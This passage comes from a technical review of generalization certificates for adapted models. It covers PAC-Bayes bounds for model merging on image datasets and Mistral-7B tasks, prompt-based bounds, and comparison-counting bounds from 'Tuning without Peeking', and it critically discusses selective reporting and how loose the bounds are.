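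The prior and posterior are Gaussians over the coefficients, each with variance 0.05, so the divergence is ten times the squared distance between their centres. Moving seven coefficients by 0.3 each adds 6.3 nats, and moving 196 by the same amount adds 176, which is far too much for the 100 labelled examples in the main experiments. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the published figures imply a divergence of about 4 nats for the seven-coefficient method, whose certificate was 0.649, and about 855 nats for the 196-coefficient method, whose certificate was vacuous.

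Directly minimising the bound made the 196-coefficient method's certificates non-vacuous but raised its test error on EuroSAT from 0.292 to 0.471. Learning a prior from half of the examples restored most of the lost accuracy. The table gives test errors followed by certificates for an image model with 88 million parameters. Both merging columns use bound minimisation.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Seven coefficients | 196 coefficients, learned prior |
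|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.538 / 0.782 | 0.341 / 0.613 | 0.333 / 0.483 |
| Traffic signs | 0.675 / 0.830 | 0.645 / 0.776 | 0.549 / 0.861 |
| House numbers | 0.684 / 0.790 | 0.340 / 0.541 | 0.309 / 0.594 |
| MNIST | 0.518 / 0.687 | 0.149 / 0.345 | 0.117 / 0.309 |
| Textures | 0.567 / 0.651 | 0.568 / 0.638 | 0.567 / 0.755 |

Unlike the judge experiments, these include the unadapted model. Merging clearly improved the guarantee on three of the five datasets. With a few thousand examples, the seven-coefficient certificates were within 5 points of the training error on all five.

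The study also certifies a fixed merged model instead of a randomised one. It restricts the single coefficient to at most 100 values, which adds at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats (less than 7 bits) to the bound's complexity term. The resulting certificates were only slightly looser than those for the randomised model.

For language models, the study merged versions of Mistral-7B by learning one coefficient from 100 examples per task. On a task about whether sentences about sport are plausible, the test error was 0.200 and the certificate 0.429. The study calls any certificate below 1 non-vacuous, but several of its tasks offer only two answers. On a task about formal fallacies, merging cut the test error from 1.000 to 0.433, with a certificate of 0.678, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An error rate of 100% on a two-way question suggests that the original model was failing to answer in the required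 format.)

The main tables also include only the tasks where merging worked (five of eight image datasets and 15 of 27 language tasks), and the rest are in the appendix. This selection does not make the individual certificates false, but someone with a new task cannot know in advance whether merging will work on it.

On the image datasets, the study compared the seven-coefficient method, with a prior learned from half the data, against training on one half and computing a test-set bound from the other. The PAC-Bayes certificate was usually lower, which the study attributes to PAC-Bayes being able to learn from all the data, half for the prior and half for the posterior.

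Learning from the second half has to cut the error substantially to outweigh the penalty. Suppose there are 100 examples and the half-trained model gets 40% of the other 50 wrong. Its Chernoff limit is 0.57. The study's PAC-Bayes formula allows a gap of at least 0.141 nats per example between the observed error and the bound, against 0.060 for the test set. The posterior could therefore match that limit only with an error of 31% or less, even if it were identical to the prior. The binomial tail would have given a tighter test-set limit of 0.53, and the study tried only an even split. The result is encouraging for PAC-Bayes with very few labels, but it does not show that the method would beat a well-chosen test set.

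### Prompts and yes-or-no comparisons

A large model can be adapted without changing its weights. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), the predictor is a prompt and the prior is the probability that a language model gives to its text. A short, natural prompt adds few nats to the bound's complexity term, and the method gave an error bound of 32% for an ImageNet classifier, within 6 points of its test error. ImageNet has many labelled examples, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses settings with fewer by using information from the data in the prior.

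Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, count decisions instead of weights. Their algorithm proposes a change to a language model, compares the new version with the best one so far on the whole dataset, and keeps only which of the two won. With the random seed fixed, *b* such comparisons can lead to at most 2^*b* final models, however many weights each change touches. A union bound over those models limits the difference between training and true error to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

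$$b\;\le\;\frac{2n\varepsilon^2+\ln\delta}{\ln 2}-1$$

To keep the difference to at most 10 points at 95% confidence, one can make 283 comparisons with 10,000 examples but only 23 with 1,000. Labiad and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks from a few hundred evaluations of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so 283 comparisons are enough to be useful.
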